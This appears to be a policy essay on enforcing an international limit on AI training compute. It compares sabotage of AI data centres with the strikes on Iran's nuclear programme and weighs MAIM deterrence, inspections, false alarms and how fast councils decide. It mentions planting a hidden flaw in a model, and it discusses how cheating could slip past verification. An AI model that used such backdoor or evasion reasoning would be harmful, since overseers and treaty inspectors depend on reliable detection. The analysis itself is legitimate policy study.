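In February 2026 commercial satellite pictures showed the IAEA that vehicles were regularly visiting the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported on 27 February that inspectors could not tell what work was being done there. Grossi had attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February. Two days after the talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and starting a war that continues in December.

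The new war began eight months after the strikes that, by the Pentagon's estimate, had set the programme back by up to two years. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including regime change, so the interval isn't a reliable measure of how long the first strikes delayed the programme. Still, Trump said in February that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme. Without inspectors, other governments had little evidence to check this claim. A state that bombs a programme and can no longer monitor it may have to decide whether to attack again with worse evidence.

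The second campaign probably did serious damage. In May, Vilches Arguello's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* summarised another assessment by Albright's institute, which described a major setback to weapons work and the deaths of important staff. But The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, based on Reuters reporting, said the IAEA's own assessment had hardly changed after three months of war. The IAEA can only report what its inspectors verify, and it still couldn't verify the enriched uranium.

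A June memorandum between the two governments would have required Iran to at least dilute the uranium in return for a waiver of sanctions, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). A week later the two sides were arguing about inspections. Grossi said that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said that they could come only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July.

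### What outsiders know in December 2026

Iran is not known to have built a bomb. The three enrichment plants that were working in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged, and the location of the enriched uranium is still unknown. On 19 November Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

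The four governments say there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. They point out in their September joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the UN Security Council restored six old resolutions in 2025. Iran is therefore again under a binding order to stop enriching uranium, and the IAEA can't tell whether it is obeying.

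The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex linked to Iran's enrichment programme, as a candidate for rebuilding it. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike the site, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). The Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai, interviewed in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), thinks the strikes caused a significant delay but that Iran still has what it needs to rebuild. By November the US and Iran were quietly negotiating again, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

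The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* had warned that a precise attack may halt a programme for a while, but can also push the work underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. The warning about underground work fits Iran better than the one about false security, because neither the United States nor Israel seems to feel secure, and both have kept fighting or threatening to.

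### The data centres hit in 2026

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September Amazon concluded that it could not recover any data that customers had stored only at two of the sites.

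Most customers lost less than this suggests. Amazon said most had moved to its data centres in other regions, using backups or copies that were still readable, and promised to replace the damaged equipment. But the attack had a wider effect on investment, since the Stargate campus in the Emirates, which Iran had threatened, is reportedly under review.

Yandex will find it harder to recover from Ukraine's attack in October. The data centres that Ukraine hit held Yandex's three supercomputers, which ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip that Russia can't easily replace because of export controls. Within days Ukrainian drones also struck a data centre that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building.

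These companies differ mainly in what they can buy. Amazon can order new chips and use its other data centres in the meantime, so it loses money and some data when one site is hit. A Russian company might need years to replace its chips. If a treaty's members refused to sell chips to an offender, as the draft by Scher and colleagues requires, the same sabotage would set the offender back for much longer. The effect would be smallest for a company in the United States, which designs the leading chips.

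None of these attacks enforced a limit on AI. Iran was retaliating against countries that hosted American forces and businesses, and Ukraine was responding to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russia is also some years behind the United States and China in AI. The strikes are good evidence of how vulnerable the buildings are, but they don't show how a government would react if a rival destroyed its most advanced project to prevent its completion.

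### How AI differs from centrifuges

How long an attack on a data centre would delay an AI project is very uncertain. Suppose a company is halfway through a 90-day training run when a strike destroys half its chips. If it has saved a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere, the remaining chips need 90 days to do the work that would have taken 45, so the run finishes 45 days late. If the company can quickly rent replacements, the delay is much shorter. If it loses every chip and can't get more, it can't finish the run.

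To enforce a ceiling as low as the draft treaty's, a saboteur would have to destroy nearly all of a company's chips. A company that lost all but 400 of its 100,000 H100s, the number Arland had in the invented case, could still exceed the limit within a month. Sabotage could much more easily stop a project that needs far more computing, as the leading models do. Better algorithms would gradually undo the damage, though. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year, a company that lost two thirds of its chips could match its old results with the rest about a year later.

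A trained model is also much easier to save from an attack than a stock of uranium, which exists in one place at a time. A model with a trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. A company could keep copies in several countries, and no attack can take back a model that its developer has already published for anyone to download. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so they can't detect the theft by counting.

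Warning the target makes this worse. Iran evidently had time to protect some of its material before the bombs fell, and an AI company would need only hours to copy a model. Yudkowsky and MAIM's supporters recommend public warnings so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war, but the target would then also know when to make its copies. Sabotage could still destroy the chips, and without them the owner of a copied model could use it only on a small scale.

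Both nuclear and AI know-how can spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran. Iran still needed years to build machines that worked reliably, whereas an AI developer who obtained a rival's training code could use it almost at once, given enough chips. AI researchers who change employers also take most of what they know with them. Assassinating scientists didn't end Iran's nuclear programme, and AI research has many more experts, spread across many companies.

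Chips are the only thing that may make an AI project easier to stop than a centrifuge plant. Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, so it could replace the ones it lost. Hardly any country can make advanced AI chips, and a handful of firms control the machines needed to produce them. But companies sell these chips by the million for ordinary business, so a government could buy many legally before anyone suspected it. China can also make its own, though they are less advanced.

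Sabotage does the most good before training ends, because there is no finished model to copy. But the evidence of danger is also weakest then, since nobody yet knows what the system can do.

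## Is joint enforcement more stable?

Because sabotage may come too late, a limit works best when nobody tries to break it. Here, an arrangement is stable if states have little incentive to breach the limit or to strike first. Reducing one incentive can increase the other. If rivals can easily destroy a country's data centres, its government has less to gain from cheating, but a rival that suspects it of cheating is also more tempted to attack.

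### The decision to cheat

Imagine a government that is considering whether to breach an agreed limit. Five quantities matter to it:

- V is the value of the prize if the project succeeds.
- L is the loss if other states sabotage the project.
- R is the value of complying.
- d is the chance that other states detect the breach.
- c is the chance that detection leads to effective sabotage.

Sabotage stops the project with probability dc, so the breach is worth (1 − dc)V − dcL on average. Breaching is worthwhile when this exceeds R, so deterrence needs dc to be above (V − R) / (V + L). If V is 100, L is 50 and R is 40, the threshold is 60/150, or 0.4.

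| Arrangement | d | c | dc | Average value of a breach | Does a breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state watches and acts alone | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 55 | Yes |
| Inspectors watch, and members act as readily as a lone state would | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 28 | No |
| Inspectors watch, but a council must agree and is deadlocked | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 76 | Yes |

These numbers are invented, and other plausible ones would reverse the results. The table mainly helps separate two effects of an agreement. Joint inspection raises d, but requiring a joint decision to act may lower c. With these numbers, a deadlocked council deters less than a single state with worse information. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by letting any member act without the council, which keeps c high but creates other dangers.

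The result depends heavily on the size of the prize, V. A state acting alone deters a breach only if V is below about 79, and inspections raise that limit to about 123. If the prize were far larger, only near-certain sabotage would deter a breach, whoever threatened it.

The value of complying also depends on trust. Suppose R is 40 if the rival also complies and 0 if it secretly cheats. A government that sees a 30% chance that its rival is cheating then values compliance at 28, and the inspections in the table no longer deter it from cheating. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly thinks that both sides will feel pressure to defect first if they aren't confident in each other's compliance.

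The model assumes that one government makes a single decision with known odds, whereas real leaders would have to guess the odds and could try again. It treats a finished superintelligence as a prize, although one that nobody controlled would be a disaster for its maker too. It also ignores false alarms, the downsides for the saboteur and the risk of war, so it covers only the incentive to breach. The main objections to MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it, concern both incentives.

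### Can rivals see enough?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could track each other's progress closely enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a model that needed much less hardware than comparable American models. The work is also spread across many laboratories, at least a dozen in the United States alone, and a breakthrough may come faster than analysts can interpret it. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to spread false information about its progress.

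Arnold describes two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss an important new design and do nothing. Fear of the second error makes the first more likely. Each side may also attack because it expects the other to, even if neither is close to superintelligence. Spying adds to the tension, because an agent who can monitor a rival's project can usually steal from it too.

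Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this to the race, as they do most of the dangers that critics see in MAIM. They think laboratories' weak security lets capable intelligence services learn a lot, and that new techniques, such as verifying where chips are located, will help. They also expect the threat of sabotage to get inspectors access.

David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that threatening a rival's project to gain a view of it is circular, because a state needs to see the project before it can credibly threaten it. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI. The problem is probably less severe than he suggests, because satellites can already find the largest sites, and a government could threaten one and offer to drop the threat if an inspection cleared it. That would still amount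 to blackmailing a company that might be doing nothing unusual.

An agreement eases this problem. Inspectors can count chips and check large training runs without stealing anything, and the inspected government knows who they are. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries flew reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory by consent. They also point out that governments could make precise intelligence less important by lengthening the breakout time, the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If countries dismantled some data centres and chip factories, a country that cheated would have to rebuild them first. No agreement could reveal a new algorithm that existed only in a few researchers' notes, but with less hardware, its owners would need longer to exploit it.

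### Is there a clear line?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but nothing in AI development resembles one. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, of which three concern the line that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and they must be able to communicate it clearly. (The other four are that the threatening state has the ability and the will to act, that the cost outweighs the gain, and that the rival responds to costs at all.)

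He doubts that fully automated AI research, the trigger Hendrycks and his co-authors prefer, meets the three conditions. AI's share of the research rises gradually, and a model trained to write better software will also be better at AI research, whether or not its makers intended that. Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they can extend those abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

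Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Courts also enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Yudkowsky holds up tax law as a model for enforcing an AI ban, but Hendrycks and Khoja consider it fragile because it relies on exact rules. They also say that a rival would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

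The comparison with cyberattacks only partly supports using vague threats, because they work better against acts that nobody commits as part of normal business. A government knows whether it is about to cut off another country's power, but a company that lets AI do a little more of its research each month may never notice when its rivals become alarmed.

An agreement with a numerical ceiling removes most of this problem, because a government doesn't have to guess whether 10<sup>24</sup> operations is too many and can tell when it is approaching the limit. Abecassis wants a line like this drawn at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins, so the two sides are closer here than on other points.

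Even a clear ceiling could become too high as algorithms improve. Members could lower it, but a government with a promising project just below the current level would have a reason to object.

### Would sabotage come in time, and would it work?

Abecassis thinks that a state which waits for AI to take over AI research is waiting almost as long as it can, and that the process might then finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections expect it to take months to years, which would leave time to disrupt it. Nobody has seen such a process, so a government would have to choose its trigger for sabotage without knowing which estimate was right. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking.

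Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a project. Abecassis expects developers to notice a corrupted training run and go back to a saved copy. In two strategy games about superintelligence that he has watched, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly. Both sides' projects slowed, but he has yet to see a game in which sabotage halted AI development. He concedes that this is a limited sample. Mazarr argues that neither country could destroy the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair.

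In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the supply chain for advanced chips, which they think powerful states could block for months or years. Delaney notes that a saboteur might plant a hidden flaw in a model, or only claim to have done so. The owner would then hesitate to trust the model with military tasks, even though the chips were undamaged.

Delaney also estimates the probability that MAIM works as its proponents expect, and arrives at about 25%. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, which puts the chance of an effective attack at 42%. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and he treats them as largely independent, although he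 acknowledges that China's choice would depend partly on the response it expected.

A state whose sabotage might fail can try to compensate with a worse threat. In the model, a state acting alone has a dc of 0.30 and would have to raise L from 50 to more than 100 to deter a breach. Successful sabotage would destroy only the rival's project, so the extra loss would have to come from attacks on other things. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift this way, from denying success to punishing the attempt, and he considers punishment much more dangerous.

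An agreement makes acting too late less of a problem, because its limit can apply long before a system is dangerous. It can also reduce the need for threats by raising R, the value of complying. The state with a dc of 0.30 would deter the breach if R were above 55, and members might raise it that far by offering trade, chips for permitted uses or security guarantees. But a treaty wouldn't improve anyone's cyber weapons, and its inspections and votes would use up some of the time gained by the early limit.

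### Would retaliation lead to war?

A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China might fear that response more than it fears American superintelligence. A Chinese missile strike on American data centres would be riskier still. Delaney notes that the United States apparently couldn't tell whether the Chinese missiles able to reach them carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

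Karl Mueller of RAND, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks retaliatory threats do little to deter a state that expects its attack to go undetected. A state that is losing the race might even accept the loss of its own project to destroy a stronger one. He considers small attacks the hardest to deter and thinks they could lead to large wars.

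Mazarr, Mueller and a colleague warned in 2025 that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In his later essay, Mazarr argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because MAIM depends on AI projects that can't survive a first strike. Nuclear peace depended on weapons that could survive one, so neither side could gain by attacking.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider such comparisons unhelpful, and they have a point. Destroying a data centre would leave the victim's nuclear weapons intact, so it would not have to choose between using them and losing them, the choice that worried Cold War planners. Mazarr's objection is stronger if leaders come to believe that in a few years they will depend on their AI project for protection. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a ladder of limited measures to keep most attacks small, and think a secretive race between heavily protected projects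 would be more likely to cause panic.

Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while protecting and dispersing their own so that no attack could succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience reduces the incentive to strike first, but in the model it also lowers c, which makes a breach more attractive. Mazarr can accept that because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, without giving anyone sudden dominance. If he is right and V is below 40, a breach isn't worthwhile even without the threat of sabotage. The political scientist James Fearon, who contributed to the same volume as Mueller, partly agrees. He thinks advanced AI is unlikely to let any state disarm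 a well-prepared nuclear power.

The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends largely on the size of the prize. Resilience does less to address the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, since protecting one country's data centres doesn't make another country's system safer.

How much an agreement reduces the risk of escalation depends on the target. If the United States and China both support sabotaging a project in a third country, the agreement removes the greatest danger, a war between the two of them. If the project is American or Chinese, that danger is nearly as great as it would be without an agreement. It may be slightly smaller, because a state that sabotages a rival while also racing looks like an aggressor. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to settle if China also restrained its own AI, and under a treaty China would already have agreed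 to do so.

### How inspections can make an attack easier

In the comparison so far, the agreement has mostly helped stability, mainly because of inspections. But inspections also reveal information that could help another state attack the inspected country. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models two states, one that might arm and another that monitors it. In the model, monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack. If no level of openness meets both requirements, no agreement is possible.

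In the breach model, when c is 0.6, inspections deter breaches only if d is above 0.67. Suppose the inspecting state would prefer an attack to the agreement once d passed 0.75. Any d between those two figures would then work, but if the state preferred an attack once d passed 0.6, no value of d would. A hesitant council also narrows the range. If c fell to 0.5, inspectors would have to catch more than 80% of breaches, which is past the 0.75 threshold above which the inspected state is no longer safe. Weak enforcement therefore requires more intrusive inspections, the kind governments are most likely to refuse.

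Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, a fear that American spying through UNSCOM partly justified. In the interwar years, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, while Britain feared they would reveal its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

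However, Coe and Vaynman also give a strong argument for inspections. They show that if monitoring revealed no militarily useful information, two states could always find an agreement that both preferred to an arms race, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would know at once if its rival cheated and could respond as it would have without the agreement. This argument is less reassuring for AI if members have wound down their own projects, because they would then respond more slowly than if they had never joined.

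The trade-off is more severe when a state can easily hide the forbidden activity and when other secrets lie nearby. It is fairly mild for large training runs, because they need big buildings that belong mostly to companies. It is severe when inspectors are searching for a few dozen chips or for forbidden research, because they would have to look through ordinary offices and universities. Inspections would probably also expose more in China than in the United States, since China's government keeps more secret and leading Chinese AI companies have close ties to it.

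Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, are much more pessimistic. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors could tell them apart only by examining algorithms, training data and the way armed forces use them. They would prefer a group of leading states and companies to make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware for it. Their objection applies mainly to rules about how states use AI. Inspectors enforcing a ceiling on computing need to know how many operations a company ran, but much less about why it ran them. However, the draft treaty also has inspectors examine the code and data of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would create the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe fear.

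MAIM's supporters want data centres to be vulnerable, so they might welcome some of this exposure. The exposure would raise c as well as d. The danger Coe and Vaynman describe arises when a state would gain by attacking a complying rival. Under a low ceiling, the rival's data centres would contain nothing that threatened anyone's survival, so an attacker would gain little beyond a commercial advantage. The trade-off may therefore be milder for AI than it was for Iraq, where the inspectors' information endangered the government itself.

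### When permission makes force easier

A treaty that allows sabotage may also make governments quicker to use it. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that a suspicious project is dangerous. It will strike if p times the harm it would prevent is greater than the loss it would suffer by striking. If the harm is 100 and the loss is 50, it needs to be more than 50% sure. If a treaty bars other members from retaliating or imposing sanctions, and this cuts the loss to 20, the government will strike when it is only just over 20% sure. Almost four in five strikes on evidence that weak would hit a harmless project. These numbers are also invented, but whatever the figures were, a smaller loss would mean the government needed to be less sure before striking.

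The rule also creates new targets, because Article XII could give any member grounds to attack a company for training a modest model. Few governments would otherwise consider such an attack.

The effect may be limited. Israel in 1981, and Israel and the United States in 2025, attacked nuclear sites without a treaty that allowed it, so strong states may already give little weight to the legal consequences. Permission would matter more to a country like Belland in the invented case, which would otherwise fear the reaction of Arland's allies. The draft's requirements of necessity, a public explanation and a later review would restore some of the deterrent that permission removes.

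Inspections also make hasty strikes less likely. A government that is 30% sure would attack under the treaty in this example, but if inspectors can visit the site, it will usually learn whether its suspicion was right before it has to decide. The most dangerous situation is one in which a government is allowed to strike but cannot inspect, as Belland would be in the invented case if China blocked the inspection. The members could prevent this by allowing sabotage only after an inspection, but then a government that could block the inspection could also block the sabotage.

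## Can a joint body establish a breach and act in time?

A treaty could allow sabotage only after its members had jointly found a breach. Council members, sometimes including the accused state, would have to recognise a forbidden project from scattered evidence and agree about it before the project succeeded.

### The evidence a breach would leave

Chips are the easiest evidence to trace because few firms make the advanced ones. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory onwards, so a batch that never reached a registered site would look suspicious. Chips sold before tracking began are harder to find, and the search would rely on sales records, intelligence services and tips.

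Large sites also use a conspicuous amount of power. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them draw about as much as a small city. Arland's 400 chips would need little more than half a megawatt, which would not stand out on an industrial estate. The draft bans research into more efficient chips partly because they would make a data centre easier to hide.

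There are also few people who can build a leading model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of people are critical to the work. Other governments might notice if a group of them left their jobs and stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

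Whistleblowers can say where to look, as the engineer from Arland did. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting, and would treat retaliation against them as a breach. These protections would do more for someone who had already escaped a police state than for someone still living in one.

### What inspectors can confirm

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, read the code for a proposed training run and check the cables. Training with the algorithms of 2025 needed much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions did, so slow cables are good evidence that nobody is training a large model there. Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site continuously, because they think chip owners could get round today's remote monitoring.

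Armed forces and intelligence agencies also run large data centres. The draft allows less intrusive checks on these to protect military secrets, so a government that planned to cheat would probably do it there.

Another gap in verification has widened since the draft was written. The draft said it would be much easier to verify that nobody was training a new AI than to verify that an existing one wasn't doing forbidden research. It treated this as a minor concern because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI development substantially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models usually matched or beat the skilled people whom the nonprofit evaluator METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the permitted models were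 working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

Some people think auditors could already establish a breach. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, and argues that this would need no futuristic technology. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and conclude that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

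A recent audit shows the limits of access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually full access so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Even people who had seen all of that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

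Inspectors enforcing a ceiling on computing would have an easier job than METR, which was trying to measure something much vaguer than a count of operations. But redactions would cause trouble under any rule, because a government would want to see the evidence before supporting sabotage, and a company would be least willing to show its secrets to a rival's government.

How much doubt to accept about a breach is partly a political choice. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side had to accept some inspections on its own soil. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

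Daley expects AI to make this kind of bargain harder. Better software for analysing inspection data would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets from the same data. If the two governments then limited what inspectors could see, domestic opponents of the treaty could point to the remaining doubt and demand stricter checks. He considers a more modest agreement, in which both countries declare their large training runs and let others monitor them, without any cap. This would reduce surprises, but a country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to join.

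### Cheaper training leaves fewer signs

Inspectors will also have to look for smaller and smaller projects if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two thirds a year. A project like Arland's would then need far fewer chips to do the same work in 29 days.

| Years later | Operations for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 400 |
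| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 133 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 44 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 15 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 |
| 5 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2 |

After three years, Arland could do the same work with fewer than the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. After five, the run would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so developers wouldn't have to report it. Nobody would have broken a rule on computing, and no satellite or electricity meter would have picked up anything unusual.

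To address this, the draft would ban research that reduces the computing needed for training. An effective ban would slow the decline in computing needed, though nobody knows by how much. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. Members could respond by lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

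### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose intelligence services have a list of 1,000 suspected sites, 5% of which are in breach. A test, such as an analysis of power use, gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not a site is in breach. It will flag 45 of the 50 sites in breach and 95 of the 950 others. A flagged site therefore has only a 32% chance of being in breach (45 out of 140).

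A second test that is equally accurate and fully independent confirms, on average, 40.5 of the 45 guilty sites but only 9.5 of the 95 innocent ones. This raises the chance that a site flagged by both tests is guilty to 81%.

| | Sites in breach | Innocent sites | Chance that a remaining site is in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected sites | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
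| After two independent alarms | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| After two alarms that partly share a source | 42.75 | 52.25 | 45% |

A government that a treaty protected from retaliation might strike when it was only 20% sure of a breach. It would then act on a single alarm, and two out of three of its targets would be innocent. If a council required two independent alarms, about one target in five would be innocent, but the council would miss about one guilty site in five. These results depend heavily on how carefully the original list of sites was chosen. If only 1% of the sites were in breach, a site that set off two independent alarms would have a 45% chance of being guilty.

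The last row of the table assumes that half the time the second test repeats the first one's answer because both rely on the same informant or satellite pictures. The second alarm then adds far less, raising the chance of a breach only from 32% to 45%. Agencies can mistake such repetition for confirmation, as they did before the invasion of Iraq, when reports of mobile germ laboratories rested largely on one defector's false story.

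This matters for the design of an AI treaty, because intelligence services often share reports on condition that recipients don't reveal the source. Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's technical body could borrow such rules to protect sources. But if two members submitted the same claim, the body might not be able to tell that both had it from one source. The draft also gives the United States and China everything the technical body learns, so their separate assessments would overlap.

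Agreement between rivals is better evidence than agreement between allies. The United States and Britain share much of their intelligence, while the United States and China share very little and would be likely to err for different reasons. If both the United States and China concluded from their own sources that Arland was hiding chips, their findings would be nearly independent.

Inspectors can settle a doubtful case far more reliably than a remote test can, because they can see whether a warehouse contains 400 H100s. But the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If all 1,000 sites were in the same country, inspectors would need seven years to visit the 140 that a single test had flagged, so they would have to save their visits for the strongest cases.

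Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that governments choose to comply. That is a reasonable aim for deterrence, but it is less help to a council deciding whether to attack a particular building, because the council has to be right about that building.

### How fast councils decide

The Security Council has sometimes acted within days, as when it imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first nuclear test in 2006. But seismometers abroad had detected that explosion, and China was angry enough to vote in favour. A secret AI project is more like Iran's enrichment programme, where governments argued for years about what inspectors had found and what Iran intended.

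METR's main measure, the time horizon, can be used to compare these delays with the pace of AI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. The last column shows how much a time horizon would grow at that rate during each process.

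| Process | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test to sanctions, North Korea, 2006 | 5 days | 3% |
| Complaint to finding of breach in the invented case of Arland | 9 days | 6% |
| First sanctions to authorisation of force, Libya, 2011 | 19 days | 13% |
| Bush's speech to the UN to Resolution 1441, Iraq, 2002 | 57 days | 43% |
| Invasion of Kuwait to authorisation of force, 1990 | 119 days | 112% |
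| Exposure of Natanz to first sanctions, Iran, 2002–06 | More than 4 years | Too long to extrapolate |

The doubling time of METR's time horizons looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

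Critics dispute whether the measure reflects real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the extrapolations. If he is right, a council has more time than the table suggests, but four years would still be far too long. The disagreement would also cause problems inside a council, because members that wanted to delay could cite Naam while those that wanted to act cited METR.

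METR's trend describes companies free to go as fast as they can, whereas a treaty would slow most of them. A secret project's speed would then depend mostly on its chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 7,700 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 36 hours. The draft gives an accused state that long just to acknowledge a complaint, so no council could prevent such a run.

A joint body might not have to act quickly, because the ceiling is meant to be well below the danger point. Suppose a system becomes dangerous only at 1,000 times the computing the ceiling allows. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would take 116 days to get there, about as long as the Security Council took to authorise force over Kuwait. Arland's 400 chips would take about 80 years. So a slow council may be good enough against small hidden clusters, unless training comes to need much less computing.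 It is most likely to fail against the largest data centres, most of which belong to companies in the United States and China.

### When the accused has a vote

The United States and China have the most chips, the most experienced researchers and the most to gain from a secret lead. Each could also block any decision against itself in the Security Council and in the draft treaty's council.

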